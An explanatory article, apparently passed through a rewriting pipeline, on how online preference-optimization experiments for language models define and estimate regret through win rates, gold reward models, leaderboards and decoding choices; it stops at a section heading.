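# How online preference-optimization experiments measure regret: win rates, gold reward models and leaderboards

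## Regret and the scores that stand in for it

Online preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between its own responses. In each round, the current model answers each prompt twice, a labeller picks the better answer, and an update makes answers like the winners more probable. The method is a branch of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a model trained on raw text into an assistant. Offline methods in the same family instead learn from a fixed set of comparisons, so they get little information about responses unlike those in the set.

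Theorists treat the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. They judge a training algorithm by its regret, the value lost by not using the best policy. Experimenters cannot measure that loss directly, so they report how often the trained model's responses beat another model's, how a reward model scores those responses, or how the trained model does on a public leaderboard. The literature also has several definitions of regret, which give values of different sizes and sometimes rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

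### One round of training

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out a loop with the parts that most such algorithms share:

1. Draw a prompt x from a prompt distribution ρ.
2. Sample one response y from the current policy π_t and a second response y′ from a policy known as the sampler.
3. Ask the training oracle which response is better, and add the labelled pair to the data.
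4. Update the policy on all the data so far, which gives π_(t+1).

The sampler may be the current policy, an older copy of it, or the reference policy, which is the model that training started from. Zhang and colleagues keep one sampler for a block of rounds, then replace it with a newer policy. In most of the theory the training oracle is a person, but in the experiments a reward model or another language model often provides the labels.

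Experiments also tend to use fewer, larger rounds than the theory assumes. The main theorem in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes one new labelled pair per round and lets the number of rounds, T, grow. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also proves its bounds for T rounds, but trains its models in three. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the use of a few large batches as a mismatch with the theory, and introduces software that updates the model continually.

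### From labels to values

Behind the labels the theory places a true reward r(x, y), an unobserved number for how good response y is as an answer to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal reward each have a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of 1 unit raises the chance to 73 percent, a lead of 2 units to 88 percent, and a lead of 5 units to 99.3 percent. The formula uses only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the odds unchanged. The difference in reward between two responses is therefore the log-odds that one beats the other, and the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary.

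The Bradley–Terry model is an approximation, because real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguous prompts and disagreement about values, none of which a single reward function can represent. Experiments can also depart from the model by using labels that lack the randomness it describes. In most of Liu and colleagues' runs, the reward model that serves as the oracle always prefers the response with the higher score.

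Training seldom maximizes the expected reward alone, because the learner has only an estimate of it, and the estimate is unreliable for responses far from the data. A penalty therefore holds the policy near the reference policy π_ref. The result is the KL-regularized objective:

J_β(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Here E is the average over prompts from ρ and responses from π. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Some papers write 1/η for β. The policy that maximizes this objective, which theorists call the Gibbs policy, has a closed form. It multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the basis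 of many online algorithms, inverts this formula to compute reward differences from the ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. It can therefore train on labels without fitting a separate reward model.

### Four definitions of regret

All the definitions measure a shortfall from a comparator, the best policy π⋆. Write y⋆ for a response from the comparator and y for one from the policy under test. The plainest version is reward regret:

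Reward regret = E[r(x, y⋆)] − E[r(x, y)]

Chen and colleagues use it as their performance measure, with a comparator that maximizes the expected true reward and pays no penalty for leaving the reference policy. Their proofs, however, go through a second quantity, preference regret against a sampler:

Preference regret = E[P(y⋆ beats y′) − P(y beats y′)], with y′ from the sampler

Both terms are win probabilities against the same opponent, so their difference cannot exceed 1 however large the rewards are. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defines regret in much the same way, first with the reference policy as the opponent. Its definition counts a win whenever the true reward is higher, even by a tiny margin for which Bradley–Terry would give a near-even chance. The paper uses "comparator policy" for both the best policy and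 the opponent.

Dueling regret comes from the dueling bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. Liu and colleagues take it over for language models:

Dueling regret = P(y⋆ beats y) + P(y⋆ beats y′) − 1

This formula counts the regret of both responses. A learner that samples a poor second response in order to learn from the comparison therefore incurs regret for it, and regret is zero only when both responses are as good as the best one. The formula can be derived from preference regret by using the comparator y⋆ as the opponent. The comparator beats itself half the time, so the preference regret of y is 1/2 − P(y beats y⋆), which equals P(y⋆ beats y) − 1/2. Adding the same expression for y′ gives dueling regret. Many papers halve this sum. In *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul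 (2018) also list strong regret, which counts only the worse of the two choices, and weak regret, which counts only the better.

The fourth definition puts the penalty into the value itself and uses the Gibbs policy π_β as the comparator:

KL-regularized regret = J_β(π_β) − J_β(π)

Which policy is optimal depends on the definition of regret. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards 0 and 2, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and β is 1. The Gibbs policy then gives the better response a probability of 0.88. Its KL-regularized regret is zero by definition, and its reward regret is 0.24. A policy that always gives the better response has zero reward regret, but its KL-regularized regret is 0.13 because its extra reward is smaller than its extra KL penalty.

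Bai and colleagues prove that KL-regularized regret, summed over T rounds, grows no faster than √T up to logarithmic factors. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a log T rate for an objective of the same form, but with direct reward feedback. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove a polylogarithmic rate, meaning a power of log T, with preference labels as well. These rates do not apply to reward regret, because the Gibbs policy can itself fall short of the highest reward. The rates also depend on β. For bandits with a finite number of options, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) shows that regret grows polylogarithmically under a strong penalty and like √T under a weak one, much as it does with no penalty.

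Preferences need not come from a reward. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no response is best in the sense the formulas above require. For such cases, Wang and colleagues compare a policy with the equilibrium of a game in which two policies, each with a KL penalty, compete to have their responses preferred. A policy's regret is the gap between the equilibrium value and its value against the opponent it does worst against.

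Any of these quantities can describe a whole training run or only the final policy. Cumulative regret sums the shortfall over all rounds, so every poor response during training adds to it. Final-policy regret, which bandit theory calls simple regret, is the shortfall of the policy that training produces.

### How far apart the numbers lie

Suppose both responses of a pair lie 2 reward units below the best one. Dueling regret is then 2σ(2) − 1 = 0.76. Liu and colleagues state that, under Bradley–Terry, dueling regret "can be rewritten" as the best response's reward minus the average reward of the pair. That expression equals 2. The two are different quantities, and the distance between them widens with the gap:

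| Gap below the best response | Reward regret | Dueling regret | Preference regret, opponent 4 units below the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The last column depends on the opponent as much as on the policy. Against an opponent 4 units below the best policy, a policy 1 unit below the best has a win rate only 3 percentage points lower than the best policy's, because win rates against a weak opponent level off near 100%.

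Under certain conditions, one measure of regret bounds another. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, prove that the reward form and the halved dueling form have the same optimal policy, and that the dueling form is between 0.13 and 0.5 times the reward form if no two scores differ by more than 2. The lower limit doesn't hold for wider reward ranges; at a gap of 10 units, the ratio is 0.05. Chen and colleagues instead set a condition on the opponent. If the policy's response is at most 1 unit better than the sampler's, its reward gap to the best response is at most 20·R_max times its preference gap, where R_max is the width of the reward range. If the policy's advantage over the sampler is larger, the conversion factor can grow exponentially with the reward range. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore repeatedly replaces its sampler with a better one.

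Reward regret and dueling regret can agree on the best policy but rank the others differently. Suppose policy A gives the best response to one prompt and a response 4 units below the best to another, while policy B falls 1.5 units short on both. B is better by average reward regret, with 1.5 against A's 2. A is better by average dueling regret, with 0.48 against B's 0.64 when both responses in each pair are alike. A's one very bad answer adds little to its dueling regret because a lost comparison counts the same whatever the margin. Pacchiano and colleagues rule out such reversals by defining dueling regret with a policy's scores averaged before σ is applied. An experiment averages the outcomes of individual comparisons, so the reversal can occur there.

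### Why nobody can compute regret from human feedback

Every definition of regret contains a comparator that nobody knows. Finding it would mean searching all strings of text for the response people would like best. Dueling regret needs no numerical reward, but measuring it would require showing y⋆ to labellers. Labellers can estimate one term of preference regret, P(y beats y′), by comparing the policy's responses with the sampler's, but the other term, P(y⋆ beats y′), again requires the unknown y⋆. In KL-regularized regret, an experimenter can estimate the penalty from the probabilities both models assign to the generated responses, but cannot estimate the reward.

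The true reward cannot be measured in practice. In principle, a win rate reveals a reward gap, since under the Bradley–Terry model 88 percent corresponds to 2 units. At a gap of 8 units, though, the weaker response wins about once in 3,000 comparisons, and telling 8 units from 9 would take many thousands of labels for a single pair of responses. Sriraman and Block doubt that the quantity exists. When people only compare responses, they argue, the data establish an order among them, and expected reward is "a somewhat artificial construct". They would make win rate itself the target. The Bradley–Terry model partly answers this objection because it infers the size of a gap from how consistently people choose, which is information beyond order, but the inference depends on the model being accurate. Sriraman and Block also show that the choice of target matters. Under their conditions on the reference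 policy, a reward model that orders pairs of typical responses correctly is enough for low regret in win rate, but it does not guarantee low regret in expected reward.

### What survives without the optimum

Comparing two policies is easier than grading one. Let J be the value that a definition uses, such as expected reward, and let A and B be two policies:

Regret(A) − Regret(B) = [J(π⋆) − J(A)] − [J(π⋆) − J(B)] = J(B) − J(A)

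When two policies are compared, the comparator cancels, so the policy with the higher value J has lower regret by exactly the difference in J, whatever the best policy may be. Most experiments rely on this identity, usually implicitly. For preference regret, J is the win rate against the shared opponent. For KL-regularized regret, J is J_β. The identity holds only if both policies face the same prompts and the same opponent, or have the same β and reference policy. Zhang and colleagues measure preference regret against a sampler that changes during training, so two algorithms with different samplers have different opponents, and the terms with y⋆ no longer cancel. Dueling regret does not fit the identity because the comparator's reward is inside σ with the policy's.

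The difference in value between two policies gives the difference in their regret, but not how much regret either has left. Suppose policy A has a value of 1.4 and policy B a value of 1.1. Their regrets differ by 0.3 whatever the best attainable value is. If that value is 1.5, the regrets are 0.1 and 0.4, so A has a quarter of B's regret. If it is 6, the regrets are 4.6 and 4.9, and both policies are far from the best. Claims that one algorithm halves regret, or that a policy is close to optimal, therefore require a value for the optimum, which an experiment can at best estimate. Measuring how cumulative regret grows requires a fairly precise estimate, because an error of 0.01 in the optimum adds up to 100 over 10,000 rounds, which is as large as √T.

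### Three substitutes

Experiments report three kinds of score, and each replaces a different unknown. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the policy's response beats an opponent's, and it replaces the unknown comparator with a known opponent. A gold reward score is the average score that a reward model gives the policy's responses. The experiment treats this model as the truth, which replaces the true reward with a function anyone can query. A leaderboard result is a score on a fixed public set of prompts, which replaces the prompt distribution that regret averages over. The leaderboard usually also provides its own judge and opponent.

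Chen and colleagues reported win rates, rewards and leaderboard scores for the same models. They trained one 8-billion-parameter model separately with DPO, XPO (DPO plus an exploration bonus) and their own method, SE-POPO. The reward model that served as the training oracle also supplied the win rates and rewards in the first two columns. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares responses with those of a strong fixed model and corrects for length. MT-Bench grades answers on a ten-point scale.

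| Algorithm, after three rounds | Win rate, held-out prompts | Average reward, held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.37 | −2.33 | 36.10 | 8.28 |
| XPO | 73.01 | −2.09 | 38.23 | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.33 | −2.03 | 40.12 | 8.39 |

SE-POPO leads in every column, but its lead over DPO is 1 point in win rate on held-out prompts and 4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0. XPO scores below DPO on MT-Bench. By the identity above, each column estimates a difference in regret for its own prompts, opponent and source of truth, but none gives the regret of any single model. An average reward of −2.03 could be just below the optimum or far below it, and its sign is uninformative because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary.

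Chen and colleagues put little weight on the last two columns. They argue that in real use the same people supply the preferences in training and in evaluation, so a benchmark with a different judge gives little information about the algorithm. This is right for regret as their theorems define it, because the oracle that labels the training pairs also defines the true reward. But their oracle was itself a reward model, and a policy can score well on it without satisfying the people whose preferences it imitates.

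## Choosing between scores during training and scores of the final policy

An experiment can estimate cumulative regret by scoring the responses an algorithm generates during training, or final-policy regret by scoring the responses of the policy it delivers. The two measures can rank algorithms in opposite orders. Suppose algorithm A has regrets of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in four rounds, and algorithm B has a regret of 2 in every round. B has the lower cumulative regret, 8 against 10, but A has the lower final-policy regret, 1 against 2.

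Which algorithm has the lower cumulative regret also depends on when the run stops. If both continue at their last values, their cumulative regrets are equal at 12 after six rounds, and A's is lower from the seventh round on.

A bound on cumulative regret limits the expected regret of a policy picked at random from the training rounds. That expected regret is the cumulative regret divided by the number of rounds, which is 2.5 for A's four policies. The final policy's regret does not limit cumulative regret, because a final regret of 1 is compatible with any losses in earlier rounds.

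### Who bears the cost of a poor response

Liu and colleagues connect each measure to a way of collecting feedback. A service that learns from its own users should minimize cumulative regret, because every response reaches someone who wanted a good answer. Their example is ChatGPT, which sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. A developer who pays annotators spends the same on a label whether the responses are good or bad, so only the final policy and the number of labels matter. Bandit researchers call the first problem explore-and-exploit and the second best-arm identification.

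Many services fall between these cases. If a service asks for a comparison in one conversation out of a hundred, in the other 99 the user sees a single answer from the current policy. Most of the loss then comes from the current policy's regret, summed over the time it is in use, and the pairs chosen for labelling add little.

Final-policy regret also requires a rule for which policy counts as final. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier online algorithms "tank" after some number of batches, so that the last policy is much worse than one from the middle of the run. A developer can avoid this loss by saving copies during training and delivering the best one. For their offline baseline, Asghari and colleagues save a copy every 160 updates, pick the one with the highest win rate on 1,000 prompts set aside for this purpose, and report its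 win rate on another 1,000. Using the same prompts for both steps would inflate the score. Saving copies doesn't reduce cumulative regret, because users have already seen the bad responses.

### Three exploration strategies, scored both ways

In November 2024, Liu and colleagues tested whether the choice of measure changes which algorithm looks best. They trained Pythia language models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters served as the training oracle, and each run had a budget of 50,000 labels. They tested exploration strategies on the 1-billion-parameter model only.

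For each prompt, the policy generates 20 candidate summaries. The learner trains an ensemble of 20 small reward models on the labels collected so far and uses their disagreement as a measure of its uncertainty. The strategies differ in which two candidates they send to the oracle. Two of them use Thompson sampling (TS), which picks one plausible reward model at random and chooses candidates as if that model were correct.

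| Strategy | Choice of the pair | Rank by responses shown in training | Rank by evaluated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The two candidates whose reward difference the ensemble disagrees about most | 3 | 2 |
| Explore-and-exploit TS | Two candidates, each the favourite of a randomly picked reward model | 1 | 3 |
| Best-arm TS | One such favourite, plus the candidate whose chance of beating it is most uncertain | 2 | 1 |

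Both scores are win rates against reference responses, with the oracle as judge. The training score averages over the responses that the learner sent for labelling, while the policy score comes from periodic tests on held-out prompts. Explore-and-exploit TS ranks first on the training score and last on the policy score. Liu and colleagues explain that it tends to pair two responses of similarly high quality, so the label carries less information and the training loss produces smaller updates.

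Training scores come from responses selected from 20 candidates, which are sampled with some randomness, whereas test scores come from a single response that the policy generates without randomness. The gap between one strategy's two scores therefore reflects both what the policy learned and how the training responses were selected. Comparing strategies on the same score is fairer, because all three follow the same procedure apart from the choice of pair. The experiment shows that the order of the strategies can change, but it used one small model, one task and three runs per strategy, so it is weak evidence about which strategy would suit a current model.

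Asghari and colleagues use a method similar to the uncertainty strategy on a 9-billion-parameter model. Their algorithm draws 16 responses per prompt and sends the pair whose outcome its ensemble predicts with the least certainty for labeling. For a prompt that asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative, it selects the pair "positive" and "Neutral" over two responses that both say positive. The label on such a pair is informative, but at least one of the answers is wrong. They report only the policies' win rates on held-out prompts, so their results apply to paid annotation and don't measure what users would lose if the algorithm learned from users' feedback instead.

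### Labels needed to reach a given win rate

When labels are the main expense, a natural measure of efficiency is the number of labels an algorithm needs for its policy to reach a chosen win rate. An experimenter tests the policy at intervals, plots win rate against labels used, and finds the label count at which each algorithm's curve reaches the chosen rate. Against a fixed opponent, equal win rates mean equal preference regret, so the label counts are comparable.

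Liu and colleagues report that their algorithm, SEA, is 2 to 5 times as sample-efficient as passive online DPO, which labels two ordinary samples from the current policy. Asghari and colleagues report a larger gain, with their algorithm matching offline RLHF trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. Unlike passive online DPO, offline RLHF gets no labels on responses from the improved policy, so part of the tenfold gain comes simply from training online.

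The ratio also depends on the threshold. Asghari and colleagues fit each win-rate curve with the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the formula gives a win rate of 50 percent, and b sets how fast the remaining losses shrink. From the fitted curves they project that their algorithm with 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 1 billion, a gain of 1,000. If two algorithms have different values of b, the formula makes the gain a power of n. Taking the gains of 10 and 1,000 at face value, that power is about 1.18, which gives the following ratios for the same pair of algorithms:

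| Labels used by the exploring algorithm | Labels offline RLHF needs for the same win rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | about 10,000 | 2 |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | about 6.6 million | 66 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 1,000 |

An efficiency ratio therefore means little without its threshold. The largest gain also depends heavily on the formula, since a billion labels is 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment. The formula assumes that both algorithms would approach a win rate of 100 percent given enough labels. If offline RLHF levels off below that, no number of labels would bring it to the thresholds above its plateau, and the ratio is undefined there.

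Learning curves can also cross, so which method looks better can depend on the threshold. When Liu and colleagues replaced the reward model with GPT-4o-mini as the labeller, a rival exploration method called APL learned quickly at first, but passive online DPO later overtook it. APL therefore needs fewer labels to reach a low threshold but more to reach a high one. If the threshold is near a plateau, a small error in the measured win rate can greatly change the label count. For example, if a curve rises by 1 percentage point each time the number of labels doubles, an error of 1 point changes the count by a factor of two. Plotting the whole curve, with its spread over repeated runs, avoids having to choose a single threshold.

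A label count doesn't measure computation. SEA generates 20 candidates for each prompt, and after the first 1,000 samples about 30 percent of its policy training uses labels from its own reward models, which take computation but no human work. Passive training might use the same computation in other ways, so a method that needs fewer labels is not necessarily more efficient overall.

### How the decoding rule changes the score

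A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or parts of words), and a decoding rule uses those probabilities to produce a response. The theory defines regret as an average over responses sampled with exactly those probabilities. Liu and colleagues sample training responses at a temperature of 0.7, which makes probable tokens even more probable, and evaluate with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Asghari and colleagues sample training responses from the five most probable tokens, to get pairs that differ, and also evaluate greedily. They decode the opponent's responses greedily too, so that both models are compared under the same rule.

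Greedy decoding turns the policy into a different policy. In the earlier example with two responses worth 0 and 2, greedy decoding of the Gibbs policy always gives the better response if each response is a single token. Reward regret then falls to zero, and KL-regularized regret rises above zero. A policy can therefore have reward regret when sampled even if its greedy score shows none.

The choice between greedy decoding and sampling can also hide or exaggerate the difference between two policies. If one policy gives the better response with probability 0.55 and another with probability 0.95, greedy decoding scores both at 2, although sampling gives expected rewards of 1.1 and 1.9. A shift from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the greedy score from 0 to 2 but raises the expected reward under sampling by only 0.04. To estimate the regret in a theorem, an experiment should sample at temperature 1, which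 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and average over several responses per prompt. The greedy score is the relevant one for a product that will decode greedily.

Best-of-N sampling also changes what the score measures, because the score then depends on both the policy and the reward model. Suppose a policy gives a good response 30 percent of the time and the reward model always recognizes one. The best of 20 responses is then good 99.9 percent of the time. A policy that gives good responses 60 percent of the time can hardly score higher, so the two policies look nearly equal despite the large difference between them. The policy still matters if good responses are rare. If it gives one only 1 percent of the time, the best of 20 is good only 18 percent of the time.

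Liu and colleagues compared both kinds of score on the 1-billion-parameter model, using the learner's trained reward models to pick the best of N responses. Under either decoding rule, active exploration beat passive sampling, and SEA, which also trains the policy on its reward models' labels, did better still. Another variant kept the policy fixed and trained only the reward models. Its best-of-N score stopped rising once the reward models had converged, because they could choose only among responses that the original policy could write.

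### Experiments that compute regret itself

Some studies plot regret directly on problems small enough to solve. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) plots cumulative regret for a learner that compares two of five options in each round. Five random numbers describe each option, and the experimenters choose a formula, such as the cosine of a weighted sum, that turns them into a reward. The learner sees only noisy comparisons, but the experimenters can compute all five rewards and subtract those of the chosen pair from the best. They plot both the pair's average regret and its weak regret, which counts only the better option and so suits a user who sees two answers and keeps the better one. Over 20 repetitions, learners that estimated rewards with a neural network had lower regret than learners that assumed a linear reward.

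Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, plot the regret of the current policy instead of summing regret over training. In their synthetic problems, one number describes the prompt and another the response, and they find the best response by maximizing the known reward function. Their algorithm picks the second response of each training pair uniformly at random, which would add to cumulative regret but does no harm when only the resulting policy is scored. It had the lowest regret at both the median and the worst prompt. For language models of up to 8 billion parameters, they report win rates over the starting model.

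*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares several measures on the same runs, using three known reward functions and ten options per prompt. One version of the proposed algorithm has the lowest cumulative regret and the lowest average shortfall of the final policy on all three functions. It has the lowest shortfall on the final policy's worst prompt on only two. The ranking can therefore also depend on whether a final-policy score averages over prompts or takes the worst case.

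Regret was computable in these studies because a computer could evaluate the reward function and search the options for its maximum. When the oracle is a reward model, a computer can still evaluate the reward, but there are too many possible responses to search. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^235 possible responses of 50 tokens.

Such an experiment can still compare the cumulative regret of two algorithms. If both receive the same prompts, the comparator's reward cancels in every round when one regret is subtracted from the other. The algorithm whose training responses have the higher total reward, counting each pair at its average, therefore has lower cumulative reward regret by the same amount. The experimenter only has to save the oracle's score for every response sent for labelling. If one algorithm's pairs average 0.02 higher over 50,000 prompts, its cumulative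 regret is 1,000 lower.

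## Computing a win rate against a fixed opponent

An experimenter can compute a win rate without a reward model and without knowing the best policy:

1. Set aside prompts from the distribution ρ that training did not use.
2. Generate the opponent's response y′ to each prompt once and save it.
3. Sample a response y from the policy under test.
4. Have a judge compare y with y′, and record 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 1/2 for a tie.
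5. Average the records over all prompts.

If the judge's choices follow people's preferences, which a language-model judge only approximates, the average estimates

W(π) = E[P(y beats y′)]

where E averages over the prompts and both sets of responses.

Saving one opponent response per prompt means that every policy is compared against the same texts. This keeps the comparison between policies fair, but the result can differ from the win rate against the model that produced those texts. Estimating the win rate against the model requires several opponent responses per prompt, drawn independently of the responses under test.

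In training, *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) estimates the chance that a response beats the current policy by comparing it with K of the policy's samples. The draws are not independent of the response, because one of them is the response itself. For K = 2, the estimate for the better response is (1/2 + P(better beats worse)) / 2, which cannot exceed 75 percent. For K = 5, the ceiling is 90 percent. The lower ceiling did little lasting harm in training, since K = 5 led on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the first round but its lead shrank in later rounds. In an evaluation, the lower ceiling would hide most of the difference between good policies.

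### Why a win rate ranks policies by preference regret

Preference regret is an average of differences between two win probabilities, so it equals the difference between two win rates:

Preference regret = E[P(y⋆ beats y′)] − E[P(y beats y′)] = W(π⋆) − W(π)

The unknown first term cancels when two policies face the same opponent, so a policy with a win rate of 70 percent has exactly 5 points less preference regret than one with 65 percent. No policy can win more than 100 percent of its comparisons, so a policy with a win rate of 92 percent has at most 8 points of preference regret.

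Chen and colleagues prove that if the sampler stays fixed and preference probabilities are linear in known features, the total preference regret of their subroutine POPO over T rounds grows at most like √T, up to logarithmic factors, plus a term that depends on the KL penalty. They point out that training with GPT-4o as the sampler would bring the policy's win rate against GPT-4o close to the optimal policy's. In their experiments, the sampler is the current policy, so the regret in the theorem and the reported win rates are measured against different opponents.

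### Saturation against a weak opponent

Suppose an opponent's responses have a reward of 0 on every prompt and the best possible reward is 6. The table gives the Bradley–Terry win rates of three policies against this opponent and against a stronger one with a reward of 5.

| Policy's reward | Reward regret | Win rate, opponent at 0 | Win rate, opponent at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% | 11.9% |
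| 5 | 1 | 99.3% | 50.0% |
| 6 (the best) | 0 | 99.8% | 73.1% |

The last unit of reward adds less than half a percentage point to the win rate against the weak opponent but 23 points against the stronger one, because the slope of σ depends on the reward gap between the two responses. When the responses are equally good, a small improvement raises the win probability at a rate of 25 points per unit of reward. That rate falls to 4.5 points at a lead of 3 units and 0.7 at a lead of 5, and it is just as low when a policy trails by the same amount. Win rates therefore distinguish policies best when the opponent is about as good as they are.

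Chen and colleagues' scores for successive rounds of DPO show this flattening. The reward model that labelled the training pairs also judged these comparisons.

| DPO round | Win rate, held-out prompts | Average reward, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | Average reward, AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.40 | −4.50 | 78.13 | −6.02 |
| 2 | 66.59 | −3.59 | 87.14 | −3.34 |
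| 3 | 72.37 | −2.33 | 91.30 | −0.02 |

On the held-out prompts, where win rates stay below 75 percent, each added unit of reward corresponds to 4.6 points of win rate in both rounds. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the figure falls from 3.4 points per unit in the second round to 1.3 in the third. The third round added more reward than the second, but someone who looked only at the AlpacaEval win rates would conclude that it helped about half as much.

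Even 4.6 points per unit is low, because a win rate near 67 percent would rise by about 22 points per unit if the policy had the same lead on every prompt. Either the leads vary widely between prompts, so that a small improvement changes few outcomes, or the reward model's scores are not on the log-odds scale that the Bradley–Terry model requires.

### Reversal when gains are uneven

Win rate can also rank two policies in the opposite order from their average reward when their leads over the opponent vary across prompts. In the table below, policy A is slightly better than the opponent on both prompts, while policy B is much better on one and slightly worse on the other. The last column gives their win rates against a second opponent whose responses are 3 units better than the first's on both prompts.

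| Policy | Lead on prompt 1 | Lead on prompt 2 | Average lead | Win rate | Win rate, stronger opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 12% |
| B | 4 | −0.5 | 1.75 | 68% | 38% |

B has the higher average reward but the lower win rate against the first opponent. Its reward is 3 units higher than A's on the first prompt, which raises its chance of winning there by 25 percentage points, but 1.5 units lower on the second, which reduces its chance there by 35 points. Against the stronger opponent, A loses most comparisons on both prompts while B still wins most on one, so B has the higher win rate. Changing the opponent reverses the ranking because each opponent defines a different preference regret.

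If A and B were the only policies available, B would be the comparator under reward regret, and A's preference regret would be −5 points. Under Bradley–Terry, preference regret cannot be negative if the comparator gives the best response to every prompt.

Chen and colleagues' third-round models show a milder mismatch between win rate and average reward on the AlpacaEval prompts. XPO's win rate is 0.5 points above DPO's, and SE-POPO's is 0.6 points above XPO's. XPO's average reward is 0.62 units above DPO's, but SE-POPO's is only 0.01 units above XPO's.

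Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities removes the mismatch. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) notes that, under Bradley–Terry, average reward is itself a transformed win rate:

E[log(P(y beats y′) / P(y′ beats y))] = E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, y′)]

The second term on the right depends only on the opponent, so this average ranks policies by reward regret. Win probabilities must be converted to log-odds before they are averaged. B's log-odds average 1.75, which is its true lead, but converting its overall win rate of 68 percent gives 0.75. The method also requires a judge that returns probabilities, because a single win or loss has infinite log-odds.

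The same paper argues that win rates of this general kind, with or without a transformation, are the only evaluations grounded in preference data alone. Its proof requires a score to respect people's preferences and to weight each response by how often the model produces it. Accuracy at ranking stored pairs fails the second requirement because the model may rarely produce the responses in those pairs. The proof does not establish which opponent or transformation to use, and the example of policies A and B shows that either choice can determine the ranking.

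### Converting preference regret into reward regret

A win rate gives a lower limit on reward regret. The slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, so a response's reward gap to the best response is at least 4 times its preference gap. Suppose two policies win 70 percent and 73 percent of comparisons against the same opponent. The best policy would win at least 73 percent, so the first policy's reward regret is at least 4 × 0.03 = 0.12.

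An upper limit depends on how strong the opponent is. Chen and colleagues' preference-to-reward lemma limits the reward gap to 20 · R_max times the preference gap, provided that the policy's response y is at most 1 unit better than the opponent's response y′. The proof assumes a reward range at least 1 unit wide. A response that meets the condition beats y′ at most 73 percent of the time, which the paper rounds up to 75. The proof then considers three cases:

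- If the best response beats y′ more than 80 percent of the time, the preference gap is at least 5 points, or 1/20. The reward gap can't exceed R_max, so the limit holds.
- If y beats y′ less than 45 percent of the time, the preference gap is again at least 1/20, because the best response wins at least half its comparisons.
- Otherwise, both y and y⋆ are between half a unit below y′ and 1.5 units above it. The slope of σ is above 1/20 throughout that range, so the reward gap is less than 20 times the preference gap.

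None of these cases covers a response far better than the opponent's, where the best response and the one under test both win nearly every time. For a best response 6 units above the opponent, the conversion factor grows as follows:

| Policy's lead over the opponent | Reward gap to the best | Preference gap | Reward gap ÷ preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.498 | 12 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.266 | 19 |
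| 3 | 3 | 0.045 | 67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.004 | 237 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the policy's reward is 10 units above the opponent's and the best response's reward is 12 units above it, the gap in reward between the two is about 51,000 times the gap in win rate. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the win rate then corresponds to about 51 units of reward, far more than the whole reward range.

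The lemma's condition applies to each pair of responses, so an average win rate below 73 percent doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. For example, Policy B wins only 68 percent of the time, but it leads by 4 units on one prompt.

SE-POPO meets the condition by improving its sampler in stages. When the sampler is far below the best policy, a run of POPO produces a policy that beats the sampler by at least a constant margin, and that policy becomes the next sampler. After about R_max stages, few responses can be more than 1 unit better than the sampler's. An experimenter can replace the evaluation opponent in the same way once policies beat it too easily. But win rates against the old and new opponents are not comparable, so the experimenter must save the earlier policies and test them again against the new one.

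### An experiment in which win rates hid a difference in reward

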